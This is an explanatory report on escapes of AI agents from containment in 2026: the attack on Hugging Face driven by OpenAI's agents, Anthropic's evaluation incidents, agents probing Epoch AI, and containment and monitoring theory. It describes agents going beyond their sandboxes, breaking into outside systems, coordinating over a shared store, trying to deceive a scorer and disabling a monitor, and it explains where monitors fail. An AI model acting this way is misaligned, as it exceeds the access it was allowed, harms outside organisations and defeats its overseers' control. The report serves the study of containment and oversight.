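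A stored copy of the web works well for teaching a model to search and read. It works less well when a website has to respond, as when a user logs in or disputes an order, unless engineers build a working imitation of the site. The copy also goes out of date, and a model may learn to tell it from the real web, which would make good behaviour inside the copy weaker evidence of how the model will behave outside. Saving a web page also saves any hostile instructions hidden in it. The copy therefore gives the model much less protection than it gives the web, and OpenAI still needs to screen what it stores.

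The cluster is not air-gapped. Researchers run their experiments remotely, and Business Standard reports that OpenAI kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the company considers complete isolation unfeasible for now. On 20 September a configuration mistake let a model get outside the offline environment, and OpenAI paused frontier training until 1 October. It had teams of its strongest cyber models attack its defences, and they found weak points in almost every service that still had a connection. The company patched its software, tightened the network rules and told the vendors. It also contributed fixes to open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and added checks for models trying to collaborate.

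According to OpenAI's summary of the exercise, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. A route that is difficult to exploit or that sets off an alarm might remain, and an alarm helps only if somebody stops the model in time. The test was stricter than real training in one way, because the attacking agents received code and configuration details for isolated copies of OpenAI's systems, according to Diario TI. But they could find only what present models can find, and the boundary has to contain the more capable models that OpenAI is training behind it.

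Outsiders have confirmed little of this. Diario TI reports that external evaluators have not verified all the fixes. After the July escapes, Harvard computer scientist James Mickens said in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that nobody outside the companies could fully check their explanations. He found the explanations plausible and thought the companies deserved credit for publishing them. He understood why OpenAI might not want to describe its sandbox in detail, but he thought a design gets safer when more people look for its flaws.

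OpenAI has since made the attacks continuous and counts them as evidence in its safety cases, the structured arguments it uses to decide whether training may go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour.

Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that Anthropic cut internet access for all its internal evaluations about two weeks before OpenAI published its account. OpenAI's rule also covers training, but only most evaluations. Anthropic had good reason to begin with evaluations, because the escapes it disclosed in July happened during cybersecurity tests. It blamed human error involving an outside testing partner. If Anthropic enforces the rule for the whole network, an engineer's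 mistake in setting up one test can no longer put a model on the internet.

Outside the test environment, companies are giving their agents more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of using an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage keeps growing as Claude receives more access. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. It would have refused to do so a year earlier, but the access helped its engineers get more done. An offline rule is easier to accept in an evaluation, where nobody depends on the model's work.

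### How much an extra layer adds

Suppose a model sits behind three containment layers, each with a 1% chance of failing during a training run. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats all three together. That cause alone has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The third layer then adds almost no protection, and the second adds much less than it would if the failures were independent.

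Reliability engineers calculate this with what they call the beta-factor model. If p is the chance that one layer fails, n the number of layers and β the share of failures with a common cause, then:

P(all fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

For the example this gives 0.001 + 0.009³, or about 0.0010007.

| Number of layers, each failing in 1% of runs | No shared causes | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
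|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

RAND asks for eight independent layers at SL5. If the layers share a tenth of their failures, going from two layers to eight makes a laboratory almost no safer, whereas keeping three layers and cutting the shared portion to 1% makes it about ten times safer. Over 1,000 training runs, a risk of one in a million per run adds up to about 0.1%, and a risk of one in a thousand adds up to 63%.

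Nobody knows β for an AI cluster, but its likely sources are shared dependencies. Two layers may rely on the same kernel, configuration file, administrator's account or logging service. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. This could add another shared cause of failure. If models from one family write the defences, test them and are confined by them, a weakness that the whole family overlooks will go unnoticed at every layer.

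The formula also treats failures as random, whereas an agent can search for them. If each of the three layers fails after 100 tries on average, an agent that has to break all three in a single attempt will need about 100 × 100 × 100 tries, or a million. If it keeps its progress after each layer, it will need only about 100 + 100 + 100, or 300. Designers can restore the larger number by wiping the environment after every task, so that each attempt starts again from the innermost layer. But the wipe has to be complete, and it isn't if agents can save notes in a service that survives it.

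### Green on the limits of the sandbox

Matthew Green's *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) begins with the events of the summer, when agents at OpenAI used a shared service in this way. It was the only service through which they were allowed to reach the network, and they used it both to get out of OpenAI's systems and to leave messages for one another. Green, a cryptographer, writes as an outsider who wanted to judge other people's arguments about AI safety. He sharply criticizes OpenAI's staff for seeing an early sign and doing nothing about it, and he suspects that the known cases may be a small part of what happened.

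In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared store of software packages, and that these instructions changed what the receiving agents did. A computer worm, which spreads by itself from machine to machine, needs a payload that takes over a host and a host that carries the payload to the next one. Green thinks the agents supplied both. If email, chat or shared documents replaced the package store, and people's personal AI assistants replaced the training runs, a worm would have everything it needs. He adds that nobody has yet seen a worm of this type in the wild.

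The argument is strong because it works even if every individual sandbox holds. A sandbox controls which files and connections a program can use, but it can't detect what a piece of text will lead its reader to do. A fairly simple solution during training is to remove the shared store or stop agents from writing to it. This kind of restriction is much less attractive after release, since few people want an assistant that can't read their email.

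OpenAI reached a related conclusion in November, writing that the July incident, in which its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, had shown why it "should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models". It now monitors frontier models in most settings, including all internal settings where the models use tools. Its concern is relying on one safeguard, and it has spent heavily on better sandboxes in the same months. Mickens also wants stronger sandboxes. He told Harvard Gazette that as recently as 2025 some people had accused researchers like him of guarding against science fiction.

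### Lampson's confinement problem

For half a century, computer scientists have studied how programs can leak private data. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how a customer who gives private data to someone else's program can be sure that the program won't pass it on.

Lampson identified three kinds of channel through which a confined program can leak information. A storage channel is a file or message that another program can read, and the shared package store at OpenAI was one. A legitimate channel is the program's intended output, such as a customer's bill, which may contain hidden information. A covert channel is something not meant to carry information, such as the load a program puts on the machine.

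The simplest of Lampson's rules is total isolation, under which the confined program may not call any other program. If it has to call one, that program must be either trustworthy or confined as well. A logging service that an agent can reach is therefore part of the sandbox boundary, and engineers have to secure it to the same standard as the sandbox itself.

To prevent leaks through covert channels, Lampson proposed that the supervising system make a program's visible effects follow a pattern fixed in advance, for example by slowing the program down or adding useless work. He expected this to be inefficient, and a less demanding option was to limit how much information the channels could carry. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard similarly caps the data that a weight enclave can send out through legitimate channels.

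Fred Schneider of Cornell University later showed why monitoring a program can't stop every leak as it happens. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), he analysed monitors that observe a running program and halt it at the first forbidden step. Such a monitor can enforce the rule "never open a network connection", because one run is enough to show a violation. It can't enforce the rule "nothing an outsider sees may depend on the secret", because it would have to compare the present run with the runs that would have taken place if the secret had been different.

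Designers therefore have to remove hidden channels when they build the machine. In 2025, Mickens's group at Harvard published such a design, called Guillotine. Its hypervisor and processor are designed together to give a model as few ways as possible to study or influence the system that confines it. Guillotine also includes physical fail-safes, such as a mechanism that disconnects the network cables. It is a proposal, and chip companies would need years to turn it into hardware.

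### Why no program can recognise every harmful program

A different approach would be to examine a model before it acts and run it only if it will do no harm. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues argue that no procedure can make that judgment for every program. Their proof relies on the halting problem.

The halting problem is to write a checker that takes any program with its input and always determines correctly whether the program will eventually stop. No such checker can exist. If one did, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker would be wrong about that program either way.

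Alfonseca and colleagues use the halting problem to show that no checker can always tell whether a program will do harm. If a perfect checker existed, it could be applied to a new program that first runs any harmless program T to the end and then does something harmful. The new program would do harm exactly when T stops, so the checker's answer would show whether T stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

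The proof is sound, but it covers less than the title suggests. It shows that no single checker can be right about all programs. Engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe, as NASA's engineers did for the core calculations of the Safeguard geofence. A checker can also block any program it can't verify as safe, so that its only mistakes are blocking harmless programs. And a laboratory can set a time limit, because it usually needs to know what a program will do in the next hour, not whether it will ever stop.

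These replies are only partly reassuring for large neural networks. Nobody can precisely define harm for a model that acts in the world, and a cautious checker would probably refuse nearly everything the model proposed.

A better way to contain a program is to avoid having to predict what it will do. A sealed room with no cables contains any program running on the computer inside, harmful or not, so nobody has to know which kind it is. A filter that compares each request with a short list of permitted ones and rejects the rest doesn't require prediction either. Both methods are consistent with the theorem, but they depend on the engineering claim that the room or filter blocks every channel, including covert ones.

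The price is usefulness. A sealed room produces nothing, and each thing that the owner lets out brings back a judgement about harm.

| What the boundary lets out | What the model can be used for | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing outside the room | Nothing |
| A test score | Measuring its abilities | Whether the model earned the score honestly |
| Text for a person to read | Advice and research | Whether to believe the text and act on it |
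| Programs that run elsewhere | Software development | Whether each program is safe wherever it runs |
| Actions on the live internet | An agent's ordinary work | Each action, before it takes effect |

A reviewer deciding whether to run a program the model wrote faces a problem that Alfonseca and colleagues proved has no general solution. Reviewers can still catch many bad programs, but no method will catch all of them without also blocking good ones. Training poses the same problem on a larger scale, because the company wants to take the model itself out of confinement.

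Stricter isolation would also slow down the researchers. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks an air gap would force research teams to work at the data centres. He doubts that the extra security would justify the expense. The article also describes a September post by an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who was tired of hearing that the company should just unplug its models. The engineer thought sandboxing was harder than the public believed, but solvable.

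OpenAI has decided, as a compromise, to cut its models off from the live web but let researchers keep their remote connections. Engadget reports that the restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". The company has not said what those safeguards would have to achieve, so outsiders have no standard for judging a decision to reconnect the models.

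## The containment failures of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and found that its models had broken into three other organisations. Meta and Google have also disclosed cases, and further incidents followed in the autumn.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

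The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. As in other tests of dangerous skills, they ran without the filters used on OpenAI's public models. Each agent had its own sandbox, which had no direct internet connection and was supposed to keep it apart from the other agents. The sandboxes shared a package store, a service called Artifactory, which had internet access so that it could fetch packages. The agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used them to reach the internet.

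OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 dates the main events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to Artifactory for the first time. |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Others find such notes and reply, creating a message board. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory. |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over Artifactory. |
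| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents crashes Artifactory. Responders find that someone has taken it over, and shut it down. |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI puts a rebuilt Artifactory online and resumes its cyber tests. |
| 8 July | Agents get back online and set up a new message board. |
| 9 July | Agents break into an application that a customer runs on Modal, a cloud company. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shares them. |
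| 11 July | Agents extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers, then run their own commands on them. |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. |
| 13 July | Agents copy private source code. Hugging Face cuts them off. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July | Agents take control of an OpenAI research cluster. An alert prompts OpenAI to start stopping the tests. |
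| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in, tells Hugging Face, and goes public the next day. |

The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's messaging platform. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently linked to ExploitGym or a related test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

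During the attack, the agents also used exposed credentials to enter one account on each of four other services, according to a July update from OpenAI (2026). They used one account to relay traffic and stage files, stored data in another and only read the remaining two. OpenAI said it had seen no wider damage to the four providers.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It went to the local police before it knew whose agents were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents nine days after they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face, and 55 days after they first got online through Artifactory. Its investigation began with an alert about activity on its own systems.

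Many accounts of the Hugging Face attack leave out some of what the agents did at OpenAI. On 19 July they used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets and became administrators of a cluster that ran sandboxes for research. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the agents "took control of a large part of OpenAI". The published record supports a narrower claim, since OpenAI describes one research environment and reports no effect on its products or customer data.

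### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had at least three chances to act before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool flagged an agent's scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the crash, responders found an unauthorised user and other signs of a takeover.

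The responders treated the July problem as a compromised server. They closed the flaws they knew of, removed a password that all the agents shared, and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the response did not know about the board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. The tests restarted on 7 July, and by just after midnight the agents were online again.

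OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have". "Should" is more accurate, at least for 27 June, when staff had already linked the suspicious activity to a particular test and could have stopped it.

An earlier response might also have changed the model. An internal research model drove most of the attack. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and never meant to release it. Part of its training took place while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI later found that the model probed its surroundings more and more during one training run, and that some of these attempts earned a reward. By July, OpenAI was testing a model that had practised getting round its restrictions.

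The failures began with tasks unrelated to hacking. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open without internet access. Another needed a missing protein database. Neither could finish the work as intended, and both looked for workarounds. ExploitGym had the same problem on a larger scale. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

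### What the agents wanted

Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They were a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. However, over 90% of the agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it.

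According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find records there showing how the scoring program worked. Hugging Face and OpenAI first thought the agents had wanted to steal the answers to the test, but within hours of setting up the new board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag and disqualify cheats, so they looked for a way to fool it.

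OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Breaking into another company did not raise their scores. METR's explanation is more convincing than the first because it draws on about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs and explains why the agents kept going after they had the answers.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, reasoning that it would help the group. One hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then did so after another agent posted a message telling it to. A few refused to take part. The agents divided up the work, and some ran experiments for the others even though this ruined their own chances of passing. The message board let them keep each discovery and build on it, so an agent's work could still contribute to the attack after its run had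 ended.

METR clearly states the limits of its investigation. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential material from the report. The investigators did not examine the events of May, the later takeover of the research cluster, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. They had too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents in at least 96 of the transcripts had also disguised some of their actions, apparently to test on a small scale a way to deceive the scorer. METR adds that it drafted the report partly with a view to not discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. The journalists Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation even more alarming than its findings.

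### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar escapes in its own records. The review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents involving six runs and three models.

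In all three cases, Claude was supposed to be confined to a closed test network that Anthropic's partner Irregular had set up. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude's task was to find a flag on a fictional target, and when it came across real systems, it generally took them to be part of the exercise.

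In the first incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company and attacked the real website in four runs. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In every run it continued after eventually recognising that the system was real.

In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. Claude had noted early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, but it convinced itself that the environment was staged, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year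 2026.

In the third case, an internal research model that couldn't reach its intended target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found that the company had no connection with the test.

Anthropic found all three incidents by 24 July. The earliest break-in dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for roughly three months. PyPI's security systems had removed the package automatically, but the two victims Anthropic had reached by the time it published its account had not detected the intrusions.

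Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. This is fair for the opening stage of each attack, when Claude had good reason to believe its instructions. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising a real company's systems. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but rightly warns that three different incidents are not a controlled comparison. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

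### One testing firm, four developers

Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents during tests overseen by the same testing firm, Irregular. A locked-down environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet in these tests too, but errors in the set-up left a way out. Some of the models then broke into outside websites and other computer systems.

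Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. He said the isolation had not been set up as intended, and that the models had not defeated it. The firm fixed the fault within a day. Lahav has an obvious interest in calling the problem simple, and he left the technical details out of an 11,000-word post he published in August. But in its account of its own three incidents, Anthropic agrees with him on the main point, that the route to the internet was already open.

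Irregular was a common cause of failure for the developers, who all relied on this outside firm to set up tests correctly. Each company could have had excellent sandboxes of its own and still have suffered an escape. Hiring a second firm would have helped only if somebody also checked its work. Anthropic acknowledges that it or Irregular could have tested every path to the internet before the evaluations and monitored the logs during them.

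### Other escapes at OpenAI

On 26 May, in a separate research project, OpenAI's agents created files and small applications on Hugging Face through a cache that gave them supervised access to web pages. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July attack. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported that agents had also hijacked a German wiki forum and that the company had been slow to reveal it.

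In November, California's attorney general filed a lawsuit against OpenAI that names Australian government websites, among other places. In one Australian case, an OpenAI agent was on a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Such cases can vary widely in seriousness. An agent that is supposed to be offline has escaped as soon as it opens a public web page, but opening a page does far less harm than breaking into a patient's account.

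OpenAI had strengthened its defences by 20 September, but that day a configuration mistake in its offline environment let an agent in a training run reach an external chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, according to California's complaint as summarised by IBTimes UK, although the run continued for another two hours. OpenAI noticed the failure far sooner than in July and the known effects were much smaller, but the same type of boundary had failed while the company was paying close attention to it.

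### October and November

In October, agents working for the research company Trajectory Labs repeatedly probed the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the mathematics test FrontierMath. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of a report by the security site BleepingComputer, gives the details. To see what agents would do with an impossible task, Trajectory Labs asked them for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist and told them never to give up.

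About 40 agents began exploring the live site on 20 October, looking for administrators' credentials and private test records. Epoch AI noticed and opened a channel for the agents to message its staff. In three hours it counted 487 messages, more than 200 attempts to reach its FrontierMath records, and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had prepared.

The researchers then moved the experiment to a local copy of the site to keep the agents away from the original. Some agents recognised that it was a copy, found the real server's address and reconnected to it. When direct access was blocked, they tried other routes. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this independently.

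In an OpenAI case disclosed on 18 November, an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised person, but it never ran them. OpenAI is unsure of the cause but suspects a side effect of training meant to make its models resist hostile instructions. Nothing left the boundary, so this was a near miss rather than an escape. A monitor that checked only network traffic would not have detected the scripts.

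Another 122 runs do not count as escapes because testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately left internet access on. A model in those runs could still disobey its instructions or do harm. According to Bloomberg, both AISI and Lahav argue that controlled access to realistic online environments may be the best way to test some models' hacking abilities. This approach removes the protection of a closed network, so testers have to limit what the model can do online.

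### Three kinds of gap

The best-documented cases fall into three groups according to how the model got out.

| Case | How the boundary failed | Outside systems affected | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | A permitted service became a way out | Hugging Face, a Modal customer, accounts on other services | Hugging Face, during the attack |
| Anthropic, from April | Misconfigured isolation | Three organisations | Anthropic, up to three months later |
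| OpenAI, 20 September | Misconfigured isolation | An external chatbot | OpenAI, within minutes |
| Trajectory Labs, October | Access that was never closed | Epoch AI's website | Epoch AI, during the experiment |

Misconfigured isolation is the easiest kind of failure to prevent. In these cases, the people in charge wanted the network closed and believed it was. The Meta and Google cases also belong in this group. An engineer can check the isolation before each run by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox, and can program automated tests not to start if the attempt succeeds.

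A permitted service is harder to secure because the work depends on it. OpenAI's agents needed software packages, so blocking Artifactory would have stopped many legitimate tasks. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, so checking for one would not have revealed the problem. Lampson's 1973 rules for confined programs address this weakness.

At Trajectory Labs, the agents started with access to the live site. They were later given a local copy, but the live site was still reachable, and agents told never to give up had good reason to look for a way to it. The obvious remedy is to cut the connection before the experiment, but people running a small study may not think their agents are dangerous enough to need it.

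Several cases also started with an agent that couldn't complete its task. OpenAI's agents had unsolvable problems, two of Anthropic's models couldn't reach their simulated targets, and Trajectory Labs deliberately set an impossible task. Test designers can reduce the danger by removing broken tasks, limiting how long an agent may try, and giving credit to agents that report being stuck. These measures don't replace a closed network, but they reduce the number of agents that look for a way out of it.

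### Ordinary lapses or models that find every gap

Many security specialists see familiar mistakes in these cases. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout argues that overlooked firewall connections and excessive user permissions have caused trouble for decades. The evidence from Anthropic fits this view well, since Claude used access that had been left open and then relied on basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. OpenAI's record also contains ordinary lapses, including a password shared by many agents and an alert that staff saw but did not act on.

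Others think the models have changed the problem. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test environment. It also reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

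The events after OpenAI repaired Artifactory are the best evidence for this view. Knowing that agents had taken it over, engineers fixed the flaws they had found and put the new version online early on 6 July. Less than 47 hours later, the agents had found another way to the internet. They went on to discover several flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. Better housekeeping would have removed some of the routes, but administrators could not have patched flaws that nobody had found yet.

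Human error is enough to explain how Anthropic's models got online, but it does not explain the July attack, in which capable agents turned a service with limited internet access into a general route out. The evidence suggests that designers can no longer rely on a gap being obscure or difficult to use, particularly when thousands of agents are looking for one at once. It does not show that such models will find any gap, because most of the agents that OpenAI launched never joined the message board, and those that did had days to work and could share what they learned.

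### What the public record leaves out

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these disclosures. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but that counts only the runs in which Claude broke into a real organisation, not those in which it went online and harmed nobody. The total also mixes different models and tests, and a single configuration error can affect every run of one test without affecting the other tests. The other developers have not published comparable totals.

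Companies also choose what to reveal. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing but had made only 27 public when the state sued. No court has tested the allegation, and the incidents would not necessarily all be successful attacks. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That figure can be compared with California's only if both are based on the same definition of an incident.

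Anthropic found its break-ins only because it reviewed old tests, and at least two of its victims had not noticed them. Similar cases may remain undiscovered at developers that have not done such a review. The companies that published the most may therefore look worse than others that never searched their records.

None of the detailed public accounts describes a model copying its own weights out. Anthropic rules this out for its three incidents, and OpenAI's technical report lists stolen credentials, source code and datasets, but no weights. The agents in these cases were trying to complete a task or pass a test, and copying themselves elsewhere would not obviously have helped. The record is therefore weak evidence about whether a model with a reason to copy itself would succeed.

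## Detecting an escape and shutting the system down

Detecting an escape helps only if responders can act before the damage is done, as with guards at a nuclear site. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July 2026, an OpenAI security tool raised an alert about unusual requests from accounts linked to Artifactory, the package store that agents had taken over. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, at 17:37. By then, according to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had read 956 stored secrets and taken control of a machine that Artifactory ran on. The alert came early enough to prevent most of this.

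### From an alert to a pause

In August, OpenAI described a new multi-stage monitoring scheme. It starts with activation classifiers, small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. The classifiers pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's tool use, written reasoning and full sequence of actions. The investigators check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

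OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the monitors detect a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

The stages are needed because even a very accurate detector produces many false alarms. Suppose agents produce a billion tokens a day and the first detector wrongly flags one in a million. That makes 1,000 false alarms a day, too many for people to check. If the investigators dismiss 99% of them, ten remain. But each stage can miss a real escape. If the detector catches 90% of escapes and the investigators recognise 90% of those, the staff hear about only 81%.

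The most valuable part of the scheme is the rule that staff must pause when in doubt. On 27 June, responders traced a suspicious scan to a test and let the test continue. The new rule would have required them to stop it, because the scan was real even though they knew its source.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. That is about 20 extra processors for every 100 whose output is monitored, though the amount varies widely between tasks. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack, and all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's earlier monitoring left out some training and test runs in which models used tools.

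In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. No monitor could raise an alert about the remaining 6% to 25%.

OpenAI tested its expanded system by replaying the records of the July attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew what kind of attack to look for. The alert would probably also have come too late for one victim. The agents broke into the customer's application on Modal on the morning of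 9 July. They first extracted secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, so an alert 30 hours earlier would have come late that day, on 9 July.

During the real escape of 20 September, the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to California's account, the run continued for two hours, so stopping the agent took much longer than detecting the breach.

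In November OpenAI described Control Room, a faster way to stop research models. It stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It is built into the systems that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each experiment having its own off switch. Someone has to give the order, but 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

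### What can happen in an hour

Even if everyone meets the targets, the August scheme allows up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause. The table shows how much a model or a thief can do in that time, based on the one-terabyte example model and OpenAI's timeline of the July attack.

| Event | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Send a harmful command to an outside system | Seconds |
| Extract secrets from Hugging Face after uploading a malicious dataset | 3 minutes |
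| Copy the model at 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes |
| Share the Hugging Face credentials with other agents, counted from the same upload | 29 minutes |
| Copy the model at 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| Go from a first command on Hugging Face's servers to administrator-level access | Under 13 hours |

For stolen data, the loss before a pause is easy to calculate:

data lost = speed of the link × response time

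At 1 Gbit/s, a thief could send 450 gigabytes in an hour, or 45% of the model. At 10 Gbit/s, the thief could send the whole model four times. To keep the loss in an hour below 1% of the model, the link has to be slower than about 22 Mbit/s, or about 0.4 Mbit/s if the thief can compress the weights fiftyfold. A laboratory should therefore choose its bandwidth cap and its response time together.

Responding quickly to an alert can cut short a long attack. On 19 July, a pause within 30 minutes of the alert would have come more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. At Hugging Face, a response within an hour would probably have stopped the agents from gaining administrator-level access, but not from taking the first credentials.

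An alert cannot undo a completed action. The malicious package that Claude published in an Anthropic test was available for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it. Preventing this kind of harm requires checking an action before it takes effect.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a check called auto-review. When an action needs extra permissions, a second model examines the request first and either blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on runs from the July attack, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Such checks slow an agent down and will sometimes block legitimate work, so a laboratory will want to use them only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as publishing software or using a new password.

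### Monitors within a model's reach

In October OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had disabled a safety monitor (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A monitor that an agent can edit or switch off works only if the agent leaves it alone, and even an agent that isn't trying to hide may remove it while tidying up code.

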